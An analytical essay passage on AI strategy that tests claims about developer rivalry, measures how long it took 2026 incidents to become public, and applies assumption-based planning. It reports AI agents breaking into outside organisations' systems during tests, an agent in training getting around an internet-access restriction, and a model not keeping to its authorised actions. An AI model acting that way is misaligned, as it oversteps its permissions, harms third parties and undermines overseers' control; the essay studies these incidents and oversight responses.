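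When people delegate work, the delegate may do something other than what they asked. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it arises whenever the delegate has different aims and knows things that the person in charge does not. Shareholders face it with managers, and ministers face it with civil servants. Replacing civil servants with AI systems might change which failures are most common, but the minister would still need to check whether the systems were doing what they should. The AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026 were examples of the same problem.

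These are good reasons to expect rivalry, self-preservation and trouble with delegates in almost any future with several powerful actors, but they are less useful for predicting what a particular organisation will do. A company might protect itself by racing ahead, slowing down, merging with a rival or asking for regulation. Selection also takes time. A badly run company can last for years if it has enough money, and states have rarely disappeared through conquest since 1945. If AI changes conditions faster than failing organisations disappear, the survivors may not be well adapted to any of those conditions.

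### Rivalry between AI developers in 2026

Claim 5 is more specific than the general statement that companies compete, so evidence can contradict it. Several developers slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after discovering that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

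These pauses were short and partial, and both companies released major models in the first days of September. OpenAI's next pause was broader. By 25 September, after an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access, the company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

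OpenAI did this without a comfortable lead. On 7 September its best model and Anthropic's were level on the research company Artificial Analysis's capabilities index. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which soon led the index by itself. On 30 September Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. OpenAI slowed down while at least two rivals were moving forward, which a developer can't do according to claim 5.

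In November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The company had filed to go public only weeks before, so it had an obvious interest in showing investors steady growth. But the announcement concerned releases, and a company can keep training new models while it holds back a release.

These pauses could happen even if rivalry is as strong as strategists thought. Suppose, for example, that two developers are roughly level and each counts only the effects on itself. A developer gains 4 by carrying on if its rival slows down, and loses 6 by slowing down if its rival carries on. Carrying on also brings an expected loss, *c*, from accidents, lawsuits, investigations and lost customers.

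| Expected cost of carrying on | If the rival slows down | If the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| *c* is below 4 | Carry on | Carry on |
| *c* is between 4 and 6 | Slow down | Carry on |
| *c* is above 6 | Slow down | Slow down |

Claim 5 holds in the first two rows, because no developer slows down unless its rival does, but it fails in the third. At the end of 2024, the expected loss from carrying on was probably low, since no developer's agents had caused a serious accident outside the company. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had caused one. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating leading developers, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. If OpenAI had carried on and caused another serious accident, it might have lost far more than a few weeks of progress.

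Slowing down may also have done less harm than strategists assumed. Reuters relayed a report on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. An asking price is weak evidence, but OpenAI evidently did not think the pause had ruined its prospects, and it could still sell its existing products. This fits the suspicion of one reader of Karnofsky's scenario that part of the pressure to race was psychological.

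The public debate in September looked more like the middle row. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else, but not to slowing down alone. Its rewritten pause policy similarly makes most delays depend on what competitors do.

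According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that Amodei was right. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. Such agreement is easy to give, and none of these replies committed a company to a particular speed. Still, Altman's promise is a small example of a developer doing something because a rival had done it first.

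So claim 5, as a strategist would have written it at the end of 2024, is false, because it said that rivalry stops *any* developer from slowing down alone. The record supports a narrower claim, that rivalry stops a developer from slowing down alone unless carrying on would hurt that developer more than falling behind. OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic's in August, followed trouble with the companies' own systems. They are little evidence that a developer would accept a long delay to prevent harm that would fall mainly on other people, which is the case that matters most for many safety plans. Such harm affects the developer's choice only if courts, customers, employees or officials penalise the company for it, or if its leaders care enough to act anyway.

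Most of the earlier claims that failed did so because of elections, court rulings or lobbying, but AI progress contributed more directly to this failure. More capable agents caused more serious incidents, which reduced the incentive to continue the race. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the race had begun to undermine itself. This could reverse if companies learn to prevent the incidents without making their models less dangerous in other ways.

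The executives' basic aims need not have changed. A strategist who assumed only that developers avoid large losses to themselves could have explained the pauses afterwards, but would have struggled to predict them in 2024. That prediction also required knowing what AI agents could do two years later, how often they would misbehave and whether the public would find out.

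## How quickly strategists can notice a change and plan for what they miss

Outsiders couldn't make sense of the AI developers' pauses in 2026 until they learned what the companies' agents had done, which took months for some incidents. Claims about institutions can similarly stop being true before anyone notices, so a strategist needs to know how long a claim usually stays true and how soon anyone would notice if it stopped being true.

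The observation lag is the time between a change in an institution and the moment a strategist can act on it. Someone has to discover the change, disclose it, analyse it and publish the analysis, and then the strategist has to read it and alter the plan. For a formal rule, discovery and disclosure can be immediate. Anthropic, for example, published the new text itself when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Changes in practice usually take longer to discover. GAO's count of how often agencies skip public comment appeared in 2026 but covered rules only up to January 2025, so its newest data were about a year old.

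### How long four incidents took to come out

Changes in practice rarely have exact dates, but some events inside AI developers do. In four cases in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests. These were incidents, not institutional changes, but news of a quiet change in a developer's safety practices would have to go through many of the same steps.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay before the public knew |
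|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Peak on 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | About a week |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Over three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | About three months |
| Google's tests | May | Late July | 18 September | About four months |

The Hugging Face breach became public fastest because the victim noticed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later. The full reports, one by OpenAI and one by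 the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack peaked.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so discovery took about three months, and publication followed six days later. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

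In Google's case, much of the delay came after discovery. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google had judged that the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

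The Medicare case involved delays at nearly every step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing its past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. That was 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

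The email went to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told Australia's digital intelligence agency that afternoon. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The country's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it. The government released the messages on 23 November at a senator's request, so outsiders waited another two months to learn how slowly the warning had spread inside the government.

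The usual observation lag is probably longer than these four cases suggest, because nobody can include incidents that are not yet public. Independent analysis adds to the lag. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on its updates page under 20 October and 5 November.

### The chance that the latest reading still holds

Suppose someone checks a claim every *T* years, and each result reaches the strategist *L* years after the check. On a randomly chosen day, the newest result the strategist has is between *L* and *L* + *T* years old. If the latest check found the claim true, and true claims fail at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that it is still true is the average of e^(−*r* × age) over that range of ages:

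chance = e^(−*rL*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ (*rT*).

The first factor accounts for failures while the result is on its way to the strategist, and the second accounts for failures while the strategist waits for the next result.

The twelve AI policy claims implied a half-life of about five years before duller ones were added. A claim with that half-life has a failure rate of 0.139 a year. With yearly checks and a six-month lag, the two factors are 0.933 and 0.934, so the chance that the newest result is still correct is 87%. This is close to the chance that a claim survives one year, because the newest result is one year old on average.

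| Conditions | One claim | Five independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year half-life, yearly checks, six-month lag | 87% | 50% |
| Institutions change ten times faster | 27% | 0.1% |
| The same, with checks ten times as frequent | 47% | 2% |
| The same, with results arriving ten times faster instead | 50% | 3% |
| The same, with both | 87% | 50% |

If institutions change ten times faster but observers check and report no faster, a strategist is more likely to be wrong than right about any one claim, and almost certain to be wrong about at least one of five. Speeding up only the checks or only the reporting recovers just part of the lost accuracy. To get back to 87% accuracy, someone would have to check each claim about every five weeks and get the result to the strategist within 18 days.

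Anthropic disclosed its test incidents six days after finding them, so an 18-day lag is possible when a company wants to report something. Careful independent analysis would be hard to finish that quickly, since METR's reviews took at least seven weeks. Repeating a nearcast every few years, as Karnofsky suggests, would be far too slow on its own.

The formula is based on a steady rate of change, but the rate often varies. In the earlier example of bursts, a result from just before a crisis year would have a 60% chance of still being right at the end of that year, compared with 98% for a result from before a quiet year. Someone who knows that a crisis has begun should distrust old results at once, because the average is little help then.

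The joint figures also assume that the claims are independent. If all five depended on the same event, such as a state takeover of the leading developers, they would all hold or all fail together, and the joint chance in the fast case would be 27%. The true figure for most plans probably lies between 0.1% and 27%, which is low even at the upper end.

The calculation also leaves out checks that give the wrong answer. If one check in ten is wrong from the start, the 87% falls to about 78%. Such errors are a particular danger for claims about actual power.

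The formula also cannot cover a change that nobody thought to check for. Anthropic had the records of its earliest incidents for about three months before it searched for that kind of event, and it then found the incidents within a day. Checking the same list of claims more often would not have helped, because the list did not include the possibility of such incidents.

### What could make observation faster

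Software can already check published text almost continuously. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline* uses a program to copy Australian government agencies' statements about AI every day, and logs the exact words that changed. It has more than 400 entries. For claims that depend on a published text, *T* can therefore be one day, and most of the lag is the time someone takes to realise that a new wording matters.

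AI can help with that too, but only after an event has been reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise reported events. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic described its response to the incidents. However quickly the monitor works, it could not have found the incidents in April, when there were no reports of them to summarise.

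A good forecast can be more useful than a fast report because it warns of a change before it happens. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus reported that people still outperformed AI models and projected that AI could pass professional forecasters by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. One question in the tournament was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, which an AI strategist would want to know.

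The win does not prove that AI forecasters are better than the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's July result was more modest. On the institute's own questions, AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

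When strategists monitor institutions, speed may matter more than a small advantage in accuracy. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten got a researched answer to a difficult medical question from one company's system in about five minutes. The forecaster in *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board. A strategist could use such tools to re-estimate every claim in a plan each morning, which no team of human experts would agree to do. Some organisations already pay for something similar. The start-up Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry may develop.

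Strategists also ask what would happen if they acted or if some condition changed, and tournaments seldom test such conditional questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

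Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose developers release fewer models in the futures where Congress passes a licensing law. The law may have caused the slowdown, or a serious accident may have caused both the law and the slowdown. A group deciding whether to campaign for the law needs to know which explanation is right.

Disclosure laws can shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state after they discover it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. If a 15-day deadline for the Medicare incident had started on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 27 August, 70 days after the event instead of 84. The gain is modest because most of the delay came before 12 August.

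SB 53 also gives outsiders less information than it gives officials. It defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it may not have covered most of the four cases. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish an anonymised summary only once a year, beginning in 2027.

OpenAI's voluntary framework, published on 16 September, is faster for simple cases. OpenAI promises reports within six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and within twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect an outside party are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about, but they go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible.

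### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could also shorten the discovery step, because they work inside a company and can look for problems it has not announced. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most extensive. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk team. Staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

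Anthropic compares this to banking supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR can publish its assessments without the company's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. So far METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

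OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined. A report published at the end of the four months, in about March 2027, could describe practices that OpenAI has already changed.

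Companies have not always allowed even this much. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. Financial ties are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

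Embedded evaluation is probably the most promising way to keep claims about a developer's safety practices up to date. It will help little in updating claims about Congress, courts or foreign governments, and a company that invites evaluators in can later decline to renew their contracts.

### What could make observation slower

State control could reverse much of this progress. At lower degrees of control, such as voluntary review, officials may learn more about a developer while the public learns no more than before. At higher degrees, secrecy may become the default, as it did for American nuclear research after 1946. A milder form of secrecy arose in the Medicare case, although the government was democratic and owned no part of the company. The chief information security officer of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without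 mutual agreement". Officials had ordinary reasons to want time, such as repairing the portal, but the public would have waited longer for information.

Much of the evidence about AI developers also comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied many of the dates in the incident timelines, and outsiders have few ways to check when a company first suspected a problem. A company can decide that it does not need to disclose an event, as Google did.

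Surveys come from more neutral sources, but rewording a question can shift the results even if firms' behavior hasn't changed. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share reporting AI use rose from about a tenth to about a sixth. A planner who missed the new wording would have seen what looked like a sudden jump in adoption. When AI changes what firms do, statisticians have good reason to revise their questions, so the data series that planners use to detect rapid change are most likely to stop being comparable over time while that change is happening.

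Human decisions may be the hardest part to speed up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than producing accurate ones. Suppose perfect information about a claim with a six-month half-life arrives instantly, and a board looks at it every three months. On an average day, the board's latest reading would have an 84% chance of still being right. If the organisation needs another six months to agree on a new plan and carry it out, the chance falls to 42%, and better monitoring cannot recover that loss.

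Observers will probably keep up with changes to published rules and promises, because software can read them every day. They are more likely to fall behind on what agencies and companies can do in practice, and on informal power, which people often have reasons to hide.

### Planning for claims that may fail

A planner can also accept that some claims will fail unnoticed and design the plan accordingly. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for this while working for the US Army. James Dewar and colleagues described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). It starts from an existing plan:

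1. List the plan's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the ones that are load-bearing, meaning that their failure would require a change of plan, and also vulnerable, meaning that they could fail while the plan is in use.
3. Choose warning signs, which RAND calls signposts. These are events or measurements that would show an assumption beginning to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the failure less likely or less harmful.
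5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway.

Sample claim 4, that private firms decide which frontier models to release in the United States, is a good candidate. Suppose a research group plans to spend 2027 persuading developers to hold back models that fail certain safety tests. The plan depends on the claim, because if officials made the decision, the group would be talking to the wrong people. The claim could also stop being true, because officials have become much more involved with developers since 2024.

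The group should give the claim an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it without a fresh check. If the group wants at least a 90% chance that the claim is still true, it can rely on it for

half-life × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 15% of the half-life.

For a five-year half-life, that is about nine months. The group would count from the date of the facts it checked, because counting from the date of a report would ignore the lag. The claim was true in early December 2026, so it would expire in early September 2027. But the president's Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend around 1 February how the government should oversee AI. A known event that could change the answer should override the formula, so the group should set the expiry date at 1 February. If institutions were already changing ten times faster, it would have to check again in early January.

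An obvious warning sign is a developer postponing a release because officials asked it to, although no law required it. But neither side would have to announce this, and the public waited up to about four months to hear of the incidents in 2026. The group therefore needs earlier, more visible signs, such as a recommendation for licensing or a federal contract that makes a model's release depend on official approval.

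As a shaping action, the group could ask developers to publish every official request for a delay. This would make officials' growing influence visible sooner, though it would not prevent it. As a hedge, the group could write its safety tests so that a government reviewer could use them as easily as a company's board, which would take little extra work if done from the start.

The timing of a hedge matters as much as its content, so the preparations that take longest should start before any warning appears. If a warning sign takes four months to become public and a group then needs six months to hire people who understand federal agencies, it will spend ten months trying to persuade the wrong people.

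Adaptive pathways, a related method, comes mainly from flood planning. Planners map several sequences of actions and the conditions for moving between them, whereas in assumption-based planning they examine one plan for weak points. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a widely used version in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each action, planners estimate the conditions in which it would stop working, and they try to avoid early choices that would close off later ones.

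The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal floods, works this way. Its planners prepared different sets of defences for different amounts of sea-level rise, and they monitor indicators to decide when to act. A 2023 review brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by fifteen years, to 2050.

For the research group, a simple set of pathways might look like this:

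| Who decides on releases | What the group does | Sign that it should prepare to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Persuades executives and directors | Officials recommend licensing, or a developer delays at their request |
| Developers and officials, informally | Gives both the same test results | A licensing bill passes one chamber of Congress |
| Officials, under a licensing law | Submits evidence on rules and individual licences | A court challenge or an election threatens the law |

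The group could move down the table or back up. If a court struck down a licensing law, for example, developers would again make the decisions, and the group would regret having let all its contacts at the companies lapse.

Sea levels are much easier to plan for than institutions. They rise over decades, mostly in one direction, so planners usually get a warning long before the danger. Institutions can change on the day of a ruling or an inauguration and change back later. When the warning comes at the same time as the failure, a map of later choices is useful only if the planner has already prepared for them.

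### The cost of hedging everything

Hedging an assumption is worthwhile only if the assumption is likely enough to fail. Suppose a plan would lose 100 units of value if an assumption failed, and a hedge would prevent half of that loss but use 5 units a year. The hedge is then worthwhile if the assumption has more than a 10% chance of failing in a given year. For an assumption with a five-year half-life, the chance is about 13%, so the hedge is just worthwhile. For one with the 18-year half-life of recent federal agencies, the chance is about 4%, which is too low to justify the hedge.

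If change ran ten times faster, the chance of the 18-year claim failing in a given year would rise to about 32%, and that hedge would be well worth its cost too. But the planner would still have the same budget, and twenty such hedges would cost 100 a year, as much as one unhedged failure. When change is fast, it makes more sense to spend on things that help after many different failures, such as cash reserves, staff who know both companies and government, and short commitments.

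Warning signs can also produce false alarms. If a plan has twenty warning signs and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the planner should expect two a year. People who keep rewriting a plan in response to false alarms may stop paying attention to the signs, or may never carry out any version of the plan.

Removing an assumption from a plan is often easier than hedging it. In the fast case, if a plan relies on five independent claims, there is about a 0.14% chance that the latest readings of all five still hold. With two claims, the chance is about 7%. The research group could stop relying on claim 4 by producing evidence that is equally useful to whoever decides. It would give up some influence over the companies, because evidence written for everyone tends to be less persuasive to any particular audience.

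Some hedges also make the loss they guard against more likely. A developer that openly prepared to abandon its safety pledge would give its rivals a reason to abandon theirs. Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, faces an extreme form of this problem. Either government might want to hide some AI chips in case the agreement collapsed, but hiding them would break the agreement.

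Plan A's designers assume that cheating will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten, they estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This gives the two countries a deadline that doesn't require either of them to be honest, but it does rely on the 1.5% estimate. If inspectors began finding chips that no customer record had led them to, the deadline would have to move closer.
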